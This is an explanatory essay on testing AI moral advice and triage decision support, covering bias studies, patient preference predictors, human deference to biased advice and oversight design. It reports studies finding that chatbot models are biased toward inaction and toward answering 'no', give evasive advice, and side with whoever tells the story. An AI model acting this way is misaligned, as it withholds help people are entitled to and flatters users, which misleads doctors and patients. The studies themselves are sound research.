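People increasingly ask general-purpose language models for moral advice. As with Delphi, no one knows exactly whose judgements such a model has learned, so testers can't compare it with a human ceiling. They mostly check whether it answers the same question consistently.

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes two biases the researchers found in the models. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, an amplified form of omission bias. Unlike people, they also tended to answer "no" regardless of which option that supported.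 Both biases reappeared when the researchers reworded the dilemmas for 474 new participants, and again when they used everyday conflicts from Reddit.

In a final experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot had both biases, while the version without that training and a version trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. The biases may come from training meant to make chatbots behave well, although the comparison covered only one family of models. That training commonly relies on people's ratings of answers, and someone rating a single answer can't tell whether it contradicts the answer to another question.

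Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, extended the test to 218 dilemmas and 13 models. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and in pain. One version asks whether the driver will have a friend put it down, and the other asks whether the driver will stop a friend who is about to do so. Answering "no" to both is inconsistent, because the deer goes on suffering in one case and dies in the other. Answering "yes" to both is equally inconsistent. These were the results for nine of the models:

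| Model | Chose inaction in both versions | Chose action in both versions | Chose the same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 73% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22% | 2% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | Under 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
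| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

Larger models did better than smaller ones in all three families where the researchers could compare them. Llama's rate of choosing inaction twice, for example, fell from 49% to 11%. Newer models didn't always do better, since GPT-4o, one of the models in the 2025 study, was more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Grok 4.3. A tester needs all three columns because a model can rarely choose inaction twice but often choose action twice, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did.

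The percentages are higher than they would be for ordinary questions because the researchers kept only dilemmas on which a language model gave conflicting answers when it played different moral philosophers. Eight of the models chose inaction twice on an average of 30% of these dilemmas, compared with about 17% of a random selection from the full set. The answer "no" also always meant inaction, so the test can't separate a preference for inaction from a preference for saying "no". Asking whether the driver will let the friend go ahead would help, because "yes" would then mean inaction.

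Changing the instructions had mixed effects. Telling the eight models to think step by step cut the average rate of choosing inaction twice from 30% to 14%, but raised the rate of choosing action twice from 6% to 14%. Asking them to argue against their first answer raised the rate of choosing inaction twice to 40%, and asking them to imagine the opposite version raised it to 57%. Having a model state a moral principle first lowered the average rate of choosing inaction twice to 21%, but raised the smaller Llama model's rate from 49% to 90%.

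Other tests vary the wording without reversing the default. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that answers could depend on whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". Newer models seem less sensitive to such details. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B each gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten reworded dilemmas. The improvement isn't certain, because the two studies used different tests and, with only ten dilemmas, the true rates could be roughly 20 points away from those reported.

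Passing a rewording test also doesn't show that a model is unaffected by framing. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) covers 129,156 judgements by GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Superficial edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, which is within the 4% to 13% that changed when the models judged identical text again. Telling the same story from another person's point of view changed 24.3%. According to *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), a model can keep the same moral position when a proposal is paraphrased, yet change it when the proposal switches between positive and negative wording.

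The wording of a case can change a language model's judgement, and someone who wants a particular answer can exploit this. In the 2025 workshop paper *BiasGUARRD*, Wang, Kunnam and Ratala rewrote 100 neutral descriptions of conflicts in families, workplaces, communities and friendships, for instance by adding emotional language or changing the order of the information. The language models changed their judgement in 31% to 79% of cases. A system of several agents that looked for such distortions and corrected them reduced the inconsistency by up to 63.3%. Even with that reduction, a model that had changed its judgement in 60% of cases would still do so in 22%. In a hospital, the doctor who describes two patients may already favour one of them, so testers should have doctors with opposing views describe the same case.

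Patient demographics affect medical recommendations too. Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that changed the patient's background but not the clinical details. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that, across more than 1.7 million recommendations, the models recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes and more often advised no further tests for those with low incomes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that some LGBTQIA+ groups were recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as others, and that all nine models showed the same general patterns.

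The models also recommended urgent care or invasive procedures more often for some disadvantaged groups, which can harm patients who don't need them. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials of ethical dilemmas on nine models and found significant biases in all of them, but open-source models preferred marginalised groups more strongly than closed-source models did. A tester should therefore check for too much care as well as too little, and for bias in favour of a group as well as against it.

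More recent results don't show that the problem has gone away. Audits of emergency triage summarised in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* found that changing a patient's gender altered the decisions of five proprietary models in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, changing the demographic details made GPT-5.5's verdicts inconsistent on two of ten dilemmas when it answered directly and on one of ten when it reasoned first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were each inconsistent on one of ten, with or without reasoning. These results look better than those of the triage audits, but the dilemmas weren't medical and there were only ten of them.

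A model can be perfectly consistent and still give bad advice, for example by always preferring richer patients. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes an attempt to improve a model by training it to argue consistently about moral questions. The trained model gave evasive advice less often (6.2% of the time, down from 25.5%), but it sided with whoever was telling the story almost as often as before (44.0%, down from 45.3%) and accepted the user's framing of the problem slightly more often.

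A hospital should test the exact version of a language model and the instructions it plans to use, on its own kinds of cases, and repeat the tests after every update. The safest role for the language model is to find facts in the patient's file and point out what is missing, while a separate model with visible weights produces any recommendation. Testers should still check which facts the language model picks out for different patients.

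### Predicting what a patient would want

An unconscious patient can't tell the doctor whether she would accept weeks on a ventilator. If she left no instructions, doctors usually ask her relatives what she would have wanted. A patient preference predictor estimates this from data, such as the answers of people of similar age and health, or the patient's own earlier statements. Sinnott-Armstrong, a researcher on *Moral Change or Noise?*, discloses that he founded and owns Patient Preference Predictors, Inc.

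A predictor is easier to test than an agent that recommends who should get the bed, because its guesses only have to match one person's wishes. Testers can ask people who are still able to answer which treatments they would accept, have both their relatives and the predictor guess the answers, and count the errors. The main argument for using a predictor is that it may make fewer errors than relatives, who may be distressed, may not know the patient's wishes, or may confuse them with their own. Some patients also have no relatives. If the relatives guessed correctly for 70 people out of 100 and the predictor for 78, relying on the relatives alone would give eight more people the wrong treatment by their own standards.

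Critics can object that a prediction based on other people doesn't respect the patient as an individual. One woman may refuse a ventilator for religious reasons and another because she fears disability, and a predictor may give both the same percentage without taking either reason into account. Training a predictor on the patient's own words would partly address this objection. But many people leave no suitable record, and some wouldn't want a hospital to search their messages for one.

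A harder problem is that people's wishes change. A healthy person may say that life with a severe disability would be unacceptable, then become disabled and find it worth living. A test on healthy people measures how well the predictor matches what they say now, and nobody can check its predictions against the later wishes of patients who never recover. Relatives face the same uncertainty, but they can discuss how the patient coped with earlier illnesses and whether she tended to change her mind.

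Accuracy may also not matter most to the patient. She might prefer her husband to decide, even if he sometimes gets it wrong. A hospital that is short of beds has an incentive to favour predictions that patients would refuse a bed, so the people who allocate beds shouldn't control the predictor.

The case for predictors is strongest when the patient has no relatives, or when the relatives disagree and want more information. The prediction should then be one piece of evidence for the person who decides on the patient's behalf, and never a substitute for consent. A clear earlier statement by the patient should override it. Testers should report separately how often the predictor wrongly predicts that a patient would refuse treatment and how often it wrongly predicts that they would accept it, because a wrongly predicted refusal can lead to a death that can't be reversed.

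### What a test report should contain

Model cards and datasheets are established ways of documenting what a model or dataset is for and where it fails. *Beyond Accuracy* recommends them as a basis for reporting limitations. A hospital's test report should be short enough for a doctor to read before using the agent, and should contain the following:

- The exact version of the agent, its instructions and input features, the date of the tests, and the names and financial interests of the testers.
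- The completed checklist for the training data, and any groups of judges that are too small to assess.
- Agreement on unseen cases for each group of judges, with the margin of error, the ceiling for that group, and the score of a simple rule such as always recommending the more common choice.
- Which factors may affect a recommendation, who decided this, and what they disagreed about.
- For each feature or proxy that the testers changed, how many recommendations changed, in which direction, and how many changed when they ran the same case again.
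- Examples of matched explanations that differed, including those that came with the same recommendation.
- Answers to reversed versions of the same question, with the rates of choosing inaction twice and action twice.
- The range of cases the agent has learned from, the facts it can't take into account, and what it does when a case falls outside that range.
- How much of the training data comes from decisions that doctors made after seeing the agent's advice.
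- Every serious fault that the testers found, whether or not the builder has corrected it.
- The date of the next test, and the results that would require the hospital to stop using the agent before then.

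## Presenting the recommendation, and how people respond to it

A biased recommendation harms a patient only if the doctor acts on it, so the hospital needs to know how much its doctors will defer to the agent. Ordinary records can't show this, because a doctor who chose the patient the agent recommended might have chosen that patient anyway. Experimenters instead give similar people the same cases with different advice, or with none. If the advice is assigned at random, differences in their decisions can be attributed to it.

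Over-reliance means following a recommendation that one should have rejected. It is hard to measure when nobody can prove which choice is right, such as which patient should get a hospital bed. Some researchers therefore give people recommendations with a fault that almost everyone would condemn, such as treating African-American patients as more dangerous. Others give different groups opposite advice about the same dilemma, so at least one group gets bad advice.

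### Whether people correct biased advice

Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent decision support in medical triage*, tested whether people doing triage would correct an agent's bias. In a simulated pandemic, participants worked with an agent that gave them information about the patients and advice, which was sound in one condition and biased in the other. The data suggest that participants did not have enough control to correct the bias. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that the agent gave no explanations. The study identifies a failure that a hospital should test for, but because it was exploratory, it can't establish how often doctors would fail in this way.

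*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger test, with 438 clinicians and 516 lay people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental-health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

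One group decided without advice. The others got advice from GPT-2, an early language model, in either an unbiased version or one the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants saw the advice as an instruction, such as to call for police help. Others saw only a flag when the model detected a risk of violence. The table shows how the man's identity changed the odds that participants would call the police. A value of 1 means it made no difference.

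| | No advice | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American compared with white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Lay people: African-American compared with white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Lay people: Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the values for the biased instruction differ significantly from 1. If a clinician called the police for 30% of white men, odds 1.54 times as high would mean calling the police for 40% of African-American men in the same situation. Clinical experience gave little protection. The unaided participants may have been less fair than they appear, because the summaries stated race outright, which could have made them more careful. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have shown more prejudice if a name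 or an accent had indicated race instead.

Overseers have biases too, which can combine with the agent's. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), produced for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied people overseeing AI advice on hiring and lending. According to a Commission summary, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair AI, but their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

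The EU Policy Lab, the Joint Research Centre group behind this experiment, has given two accounts of it that seem to conflict but could both be right. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that they were just as likely to follow a biased AI as a fair one, and concluded that oversight might even perpetuate discrimination. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reported that overseers followed the advice 55% of the time, whether or not the AI was biased. If each decision was a choice between two applicants, people who ignored the advice entirely would still agree with it about half the time. The result would then show that the overseers failed to distinguish a fair AI from a biased one, but not that they deferred to either.

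HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which deference is easier to see. Participants picked three of five job candidates to interview, first without AI and then with AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and people's choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions.

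Someone may also notice a fault and leave it uncorrected because it suits them. In *Algorithms as partners in crime* (2023), people who could correct a machine's bad decisions took advantage of them instead. Ward staff under pressure to free beds would face a similar temptation if their agent recommended the ward over intensive care too often.

### Moral advice from algorithms and chatbots

Warning people about an adviser does not reliably make them sceptical. *Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2022) reports online experiments that gave people an algorithm's advice on an ethical dilemma and varied what they knew about the algorithm. People trusted the advice when they knew nothing about the training data, and even when they had learned something that should have made them distrust it. A hospital therefore can't assume that a doctor who has read a critical test report will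 discount the agent's advice accordingly.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, then tested ChatGPT. In December 2022, two weeks after its release, they asked it in several wordings whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. They showed each participant one of these answers and one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one, switching a runaway trolley to another track kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

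The advice shifted people's judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority's judgement. The effect was almost the same when the researchers attributed the text to a human moral adviser. Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice. The judgements they said they would have made still differed depending on the advice they had read, so many of them had adopted the adviser's position without realising it. Only 67% thought that the other participants would have made the same judgement without advice.

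The experiment probably overstates the average effect. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. This followed their published plan, but people who remember advice probably paid more attention to it. The experiment also used a dilemma that few people ever face, whereas a doctor allocating beds has training and practice to draw on.

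Other experiments suggest that it matters little whether advice comes from an AI or a human. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found in two studies with 1,925 participants that advice from ChatGPT had a similar effect to advice from an expert. People who were more afraid of making a wrong decision were more susceptible, regardless of how much they trusted AI. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice*, tested 1,572 people and found that AI-generated advice could lead them to break ethical rules for profit, even if they knew it came from an AI. Human advice was equally effective.

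These results have limits. In Ikeda's studies, decisions based on negative emotions were harder to influence. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports that lay people deciding how urgently to seek care often ignored incorrect advice, especially from ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's advice didn't improve their decisions overall, while a good symptom-assessment app did.

Many newer models contradict themselves less than the ChatGPT of 2022 did. This makes their advice better, but it doesn't make people more resistant to it. A consistent model that slightly favors younger patients pushes every doctor who consults it in that direction, whereas an inconsistent one may push a doctor in different directions on different nights.

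### Advisers that share a person's values

A hospital could fit an agent to each doctor's values in the hope of giving the doctor advice worth following. Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, tested something close to this with choices about who should receive a kidney. Participants received no recommendations, recommendations from an AI with values similar to theirs, or recommendations from an AI with dissimilar values. The dissimilar AI changed more decisions overall, but when participants disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to follow the recommendation if it came from the similar one.

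Both findings can be true because a dissimilar AI disagrees more often. Suppose it disagrees with a doctor on 40 of 100 cases and she defers to it in a quarter of them, which changes ten decisions. A similar AI might disagree on ten cases and change five decisions if she defers to it in half. The similar AI changes fewer decisions, but she defers to it more readily when they disagree, so she is more likely to accept its mistakes.

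Sharing a person's values is also different from reaching the conclusion those values favour. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested these separately in an experiment with 121 people in the United States and Britain. Participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then read three chatbots' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For someone who valued family, one chatbot might recommend keeping the family time to be present for the children. Another might recommend the same choice because it left the person free for a better job later. The third might recommend the promotion because the money would help the family.

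When choosing which chatbot to ask, participants most often picked the one that argued from their own values for the opposite decision (40% of choices). They picked it about 8 percentage points more often than the one that matched both their values and their decision, and 10 points more often than the one that matched only their decision. Perhaps they wanted to hear an objection they could take seriously. The preference weakened when they imagined using the chatbots for new tasks. Participants rejected all three chatbots in 12% of choices about consulting one, rising to 38% of choices about letting one act on their behalf.

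Park and colleagues measured preferences between advisers, so their results can't show which adviser leads to better decisions. But the results do suggest that an agent a doctor already agrees with in principle could be used to present the best case for the other patient in terms the doctor accepts.

### Whether people with AI do better than either alone

When a decision has a right answer, researchers can compare how well people, AI and the two together perform. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

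In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

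A simple example shows how both results can occur. Suppose a doctor forecasts survival correctly for 70 patients out of 100 and the agent for 80. If the doctor can't tell when the agent is wrong and follows it in a random half of cases, she will be right for 75 on average, which is better than she does alone but worse than the agent does alone. To beat 80, she would have to recognise enough of the cases in which she is right and the agent is wrong.

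Results varied very widely between experiments, so the averages can't predict the result on a particular ward. The automated analysis may also contain errors, since the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Asking whether the doctor or the agent is "better alone" is useful for the agent's survival forecasts, which the hospital can check against what happened, but nobody can say which is better alone at deciding who should get the bed.

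*AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI divided the work. This is only an association, but it fits a division of work in which the agent forecasts survival and the doctor weighs one patient's claim against the other's.

### Instruction or information

The crisis hotline experiment is the best evidence that wording matters. An instruction from the biased model to call the police multiplied the odds of a call by 2.82 among clinicians and 3.82 among lay people. A flag from the same model had no detectable effect on either group.

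But flags also weakened good advice. With the unbiased model, an instruction multiplied the odds by 2.74 among clinicians, and a flag multiplied them by 1.57. Lay people didn't respond significantly even to the unbiased flags, so the flags protected them mainly by having little influence on them.

Clinicians seem to have been more discerning, since they followed unbiased flags and disregarded biased ones. But Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may simply have found the number of biased flags unreasonable, because the biased model recommended police more often. Clinicians might have been less suspicious of a model that flagged a normal number of calls but chose the wrong ones.

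The advantage of flags is also less certain for race than for religion. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, participants' treatment of Muslim men clearly differed between biased instructions and biased flags, but the difference for African-American men could be due to chance.

*Owning Decisions* argues on philosophical grounds for giving people information instead of recommendations. Any recommendation presupposes a judgement about what matters, and information leaves more of that judgement to the person. The paper also warns that information isn't neutral. Two accurate displays could point the doctor with one bed to different patients. The man looks like the obvious choice if the doctor sees only each patient's chance of survival in the bed, but the woman does if the doctor sees how much the bed would raise each patient's chance. The hospital should show each patient's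 estimated chance of survival with and without the bed, with the gain next to them, and list the patients in an order that doesn't depend on the agent's preference.

### One answer or the spread of opinion

In the experiments described so far, the adviser gave people a single position, so the evidence for showing them how opinion divides is indirect. A single answer hides any disagreement among the judges, and a doctor who knows that her colleagues disagree has a reason to examine the case herself.

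But a majority can also be persuasive simply because it is a majority. In the triage simulation of 2021, health professionals deferred to what they believed were other doctors. The experiments with ChatGPT also give no reason to think people resist advice more when it comes from other people. In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a person. Those with less expertise in the task were especially inclined to agree with the advice.

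The Amsterdam system for decisions about life support shows the percentage of colleagues who would make each choice. A model predicts this percentage from 36 doctors' answers about invented patients, but a doctor could easily take "60% of colleagues" to mean that colleagues have considered her patient. A better caption would label the figure as a prediction and state who the doctors were and how many took part. It could also give the consideration that most favours the minority's choice, so that the doctor learns why some people would disagree.

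The hospital can test the display before using it. It could give all its doctors the same invented cases, showing half of them a single recommendation and the other half the predicted division of opinion, and plant errors in the advice for a few cases. If the second group rejects more of the planted errors without rejecting more of the sound advice, the display is worth using.

### Before or after the doctor's own judgement

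Someone who sees advice first may look mainly for facts that support it. *Do as AI say* proposes, as one explanation for its results, that the suggested diagnosis anchored physicians and directed their attention to features that fitted it. Asking the doctor to decide first should reduce this risk, because she has to look at both patients without knowing which one the agent favours.

Advice can still influence doctors who decide first. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, had 32 physicians estimate from the charts how likely 59 critically ill patients were to survive. Each physician then saw a probability computed by an AI system. According to LISAvienna, which promotes life sciences in Vienna, the AI shifted their estimates of mortality by about 30% on average.

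Such a shift can be an improvement. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, physicians answered questions about a patient before and after receiving AI assistance. Before the assistance, only 12% answered the triage question correctly by choosing to give a full dose of aspirin and refer the patient to the emergency department. Most of the rest wanted a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have sent the patient home for a week. Many of the later gains in accuracy came on this question, so committing to an answer didn't stop these physicians from correcting it.

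Campagner et al. (2026) analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions, and identified two opposite biases, self-anchoring (staying too close to one's own first answer) and automation bias (giving too much weight to the machine). Clinicians' agreement with the AI reached 81%, but how appropriately they relied on it varied.

The rate of agreement alone is a poor measure of reliance. If a doctor's final answers match the agent's in 81 cases out of 100, the advice changed at most a few decisions if 78 of the doctor's first answers already matched, but at least 31 if only 50 did. The hospital can't distinguish these two cases without the first answers. Asking doctors whether the advice influenced them may not reveal it, since most of the people whom ChatGPT had influenced were unaware of it.

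The system should therefore record the doctor's choice before revealing the agent's. She can still change her mind, but should then note which fact or argument persuaded her. When the two choices agree, she can go straight to the next case, which makes up for some of the time the extra step takes. But recording her choice first serves no purpose if doctors enter a hasty answer just to see the advice. The hospital can check for this by measuring how long they spend on the patient's file before answering.

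### Confidence figures, lists of factors and contrasts

Van der Waa and colleagues included all three of these in their design for an advisory agent, but their experiment didn't test them separately.

A confidence figure helps only if the doctor knows what it refers to. "80%" might be the patient's chance of survival, the share of judges who would favour the patient, or the probability that the agent has correctly predicted the majority's choice. The figure should also be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the predictions marked 80% turn out to be correct. Calibration doesn't make the majority's choice morally right, so it is best to use the word "confidence" only for forecasts the hospital can check.

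With a logit model, a list of factors comes straight from the weights. Suppose, with weights invented for illustration, that each extra 10 points of survival gained from the bed add 0.5 to a patient's score and each decade of age subtracts 0.6. The woman would gain 10 points more than the man, which puts her ahead by 0.5. She is also 27 years older, which puts her behind by 1.62. The man leads by 1.12, so the model predicts that 75% of judges would choose him:

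e^1.12 ÷ (e^1.12 + 1) ≈ 0.75

A doctor who prefers the woman will probably want to know why she wasn't recommended, and a contrast explains this. Without age, the woman would lead by 0.5, and the model would predict 62% support for her. The doctor learns that the recommendation depends entirely on how much age should count. If she thinks it shouldn't count at all, she has a clear reason to reject the recommendation. A list of factors would contain the same facts, but she would have to work out the consequence herself.

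Some evidence suggests that explanations help. *AutoAnalysis* found that AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave an explanation. But these experiments differed in other ways too, so the explanations may not have been the cause. Performance is also harder to define for a moral choice than for most tasks.

Other evidence suggests that an explanation can make an adviser seem competent without helping people find its errors. Park and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was correct, and Adam and colleagues cite work suggesting that explanations can make mistakes harder to detect. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even though they were told how it worked and used it over several rounds.

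People also don't necessarily weigh the reasons they receive. In a 2026 experiment on moral advice, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found that users accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, even when it supposedly came from a moral adviser instead of a chatbot. They suggest that advice may offer people an easy escape from a dilemma. If so, a doctor who wants relief from a painful choice may accept the recommendation without reading the explanation, as one professional in the 2021 simulation did.

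Agreement makes this worse, since people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they like its conclusion, according to other research that Park and colleagues cite. An explanation should therefore be short and appear where it could change a decision. If the doctor and the agent disagree, the system can show the one factor behind the disagreement. If they agree, it can occasionally show the strongest reason for choosing the other patient. Testers should count how many wrong recommendations doctors reject with and without the explanation, because asking whether they found it helpful measures only their trust.

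### Withholding advice

The agent can also withhold a recommendation when it is likely to be wrong or when the judges are divided. In a method called learning to defer, the builder trains a model together with a rule for when to leave a case to a person. The rule compares how often the model and the person are right about similar cases.

Suppose that 80 of 100 patients have common illnesses and 20 have rare ones. The agent forecasts survival correctly for 85% of the common cases and 55% of the rare ones, while the doctor gets 75% and 70% right. Alone, the agent would be right for 79 patients and the doctor for 74. If the agent gives forecasts only for the common illnesses, and the doctor relies on them and forecasts the rare cases herself, they would be right for 82, more than either alone. The total would be lower if she overruled correct forecasts.

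To learn such a rule, the builder needs past cases that include the doctor's own forecast, the model's forecast and the outcome. Such data can't exist for the question of who ought to get the bed, so learning to defer can improve the agent's forecasts, but the agent can't use it to learn which moral questions it shouldn't answer.

A prediction set is another way to express uncertainty. Instead of one answer, the agent lists every option it can't reasonably rule out. To decide what goes on the list for patients who could go to intensive care, a ward or home, the builder can proceed as follows:

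1. Set aside 99 patients whom the model has not seen, each with one judge's choice of care.
2. For each patient, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. A large result means that the choice surprised the model.
3. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For each new patient, list every option with a probability of at least 0.20 (1 − 0.80).

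If the model gives a new patient 55% for intensive care, 30% for the ward and 15% for home, the set contains intensive care and the ward. If it gives 92%, 6% and 2%, the set contains only intensive care. As long as new patients and judges resemble those in the sample, the set will include a judge's choice at least 90% of the time on average. When two patients compete for one bed, a set that contains both patients provides no recommendation.

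The guarantee holds on average, so it can be met even when results are poor for a minority. If the sets include the judge's choice for 95% of younger patients but only 70% of older ones, and 80% of patients are younger, the overall figure is still 90%. The builder should calibrate the threshold separately for each group that matters. The guarantee is also about what judges choose, so if nearly all of them share a prejudice, the set will contain a single option and the agent will appear certain.

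Withholding advice can also affect how the doctor decides. If the agent gives no advice on the 30 hardest cases in 100, she may reasonably trust it more on the other 70 and then miss the errors that remain. She may also have had too little practice at deciding alone, even though she must now decide the hardest cases herself. When the agent makes no recommendation, it should still show the survival estimates and explain why it isn't making one, for example because the judges are divided or the patient is younger than anyone in the data. The doctor needs to know the reason because she might consult a colleague about a moral disagreement but would need more medical information about an unfamiliar patient.

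## Building human oversight into the system

A doctor who suspects that a recommendation is wrong also needs the power, time and support to reject it. Other people must be able to catch what she misses, including faults that show only across many patients. Human oversight covers both. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress that oversight is a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means to prevent it.

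### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for effective oversight:

- Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, the risks and the ways to reduce them.
- Self-control: she can choose a course of action and carry it out.
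- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risks and gives other interests their proper weight.

Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the paper's conditions for moral responsibility. An overseer who lacks one of them can't fairly be blamed for missing an error. Sterz and colleagues reached these conditions by argument, not by experiment, and they leave open how much of each is enough. A hospital has to decide how much is enough for its own ward by turning the conditions into requirements it can test.

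The doctor needs the authority to overrule the agent's recommendation, and her decision has to take effect. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. An override button would also be a pseudo-option if the ward had already started moving a patient on the agent's recommendation. The system should therefore not reserve a bed or notify anyone until the doctor has decided. The hospital can test this in a drill by having doctors reject a recommendation and checking which patient the porters come to collect.

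She also needs information that the agent lacks. If she sees only the agent's summary, she can't discover that a nurse wrote down the woman's refusal of intensive care. She should be able to examine both patients, talk to the nurses and open the full files, and the screen should list the facts the agent can't take into account. As Gaube and colleagues point out, overseers must also notice the information and interpret it correctly. A warning that the survival forecast is unreliable might be missing, might be on a screen nobody opens, or might make the doctor think that the patient's chances are poor. Each of these faults needs a different fix, so testers should find out whether doctors lack the information, overlook it or misread it.

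Time pressure can undermine both an overseer's knowledge and their power. Once the hospital knows how long difficult cases take, it should limit the number of cases an hour and call in a colleague when more arrive. A doctor near the end of a long night shift may have full authority but too little concentration to use it, and whoever draws up the rota should address this. Dull work also reduces concentration, because people find it hard to stay alert while watching a system that rarely fails.

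Skilled oversight requires knowing both the medicine and how the agent goes wrong. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who see a system's errors in training can become better at spotting them later. They also describe "learned carelessness", in which people check a reliable system less and less because skipping checks has no bad consequences. Training should therefore include planted errors, and doctors should repeat it after working with the agent for a while. It should also include cases where the agent is right and most doctors are wrong, since doctors who learn only to distrust the agent will reject good advice.

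Finally, disagreeing with the agent must carry no penalty. If a doctor has to file a report whenever she overrides the agent, she may accept a recommendation she believes is wrong just to avoid justifying herself. The system should require the same amount of explanation whether she agrees or disagrees. Managers shouldn't set targets for the override rate or reward doctors for clearing cases quickly.

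The person who oversees a decision-support system can have a conflict of interest. According to AlgoSoc, the overseer is typically the person who uses the system. For example, a doctor who is supposed to check an agent's advice may also be under orders to free beds for the night, and the advice may help her do that. Someone who isn't responsible for that night's beds should therefore review the decisions afterwards.

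Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add requirements for the whole system. It should have an explicit "moral operational design domain", a written statement of the situations in which people ought to use it. These may be fewer than the situations in which it can work. For example, the triage agent may be able to suggest which patient should give up a bed for another, but the hospital may decide that it must never do so. The software should then refuse the request. People and agents also need compatible representations of the task. If the agent's "frailty" is a score from before admission and the doctor takes it to mean how weak the patient looks tonight, the doctor will disagree with the agent without knowing why.

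### Review as error detection

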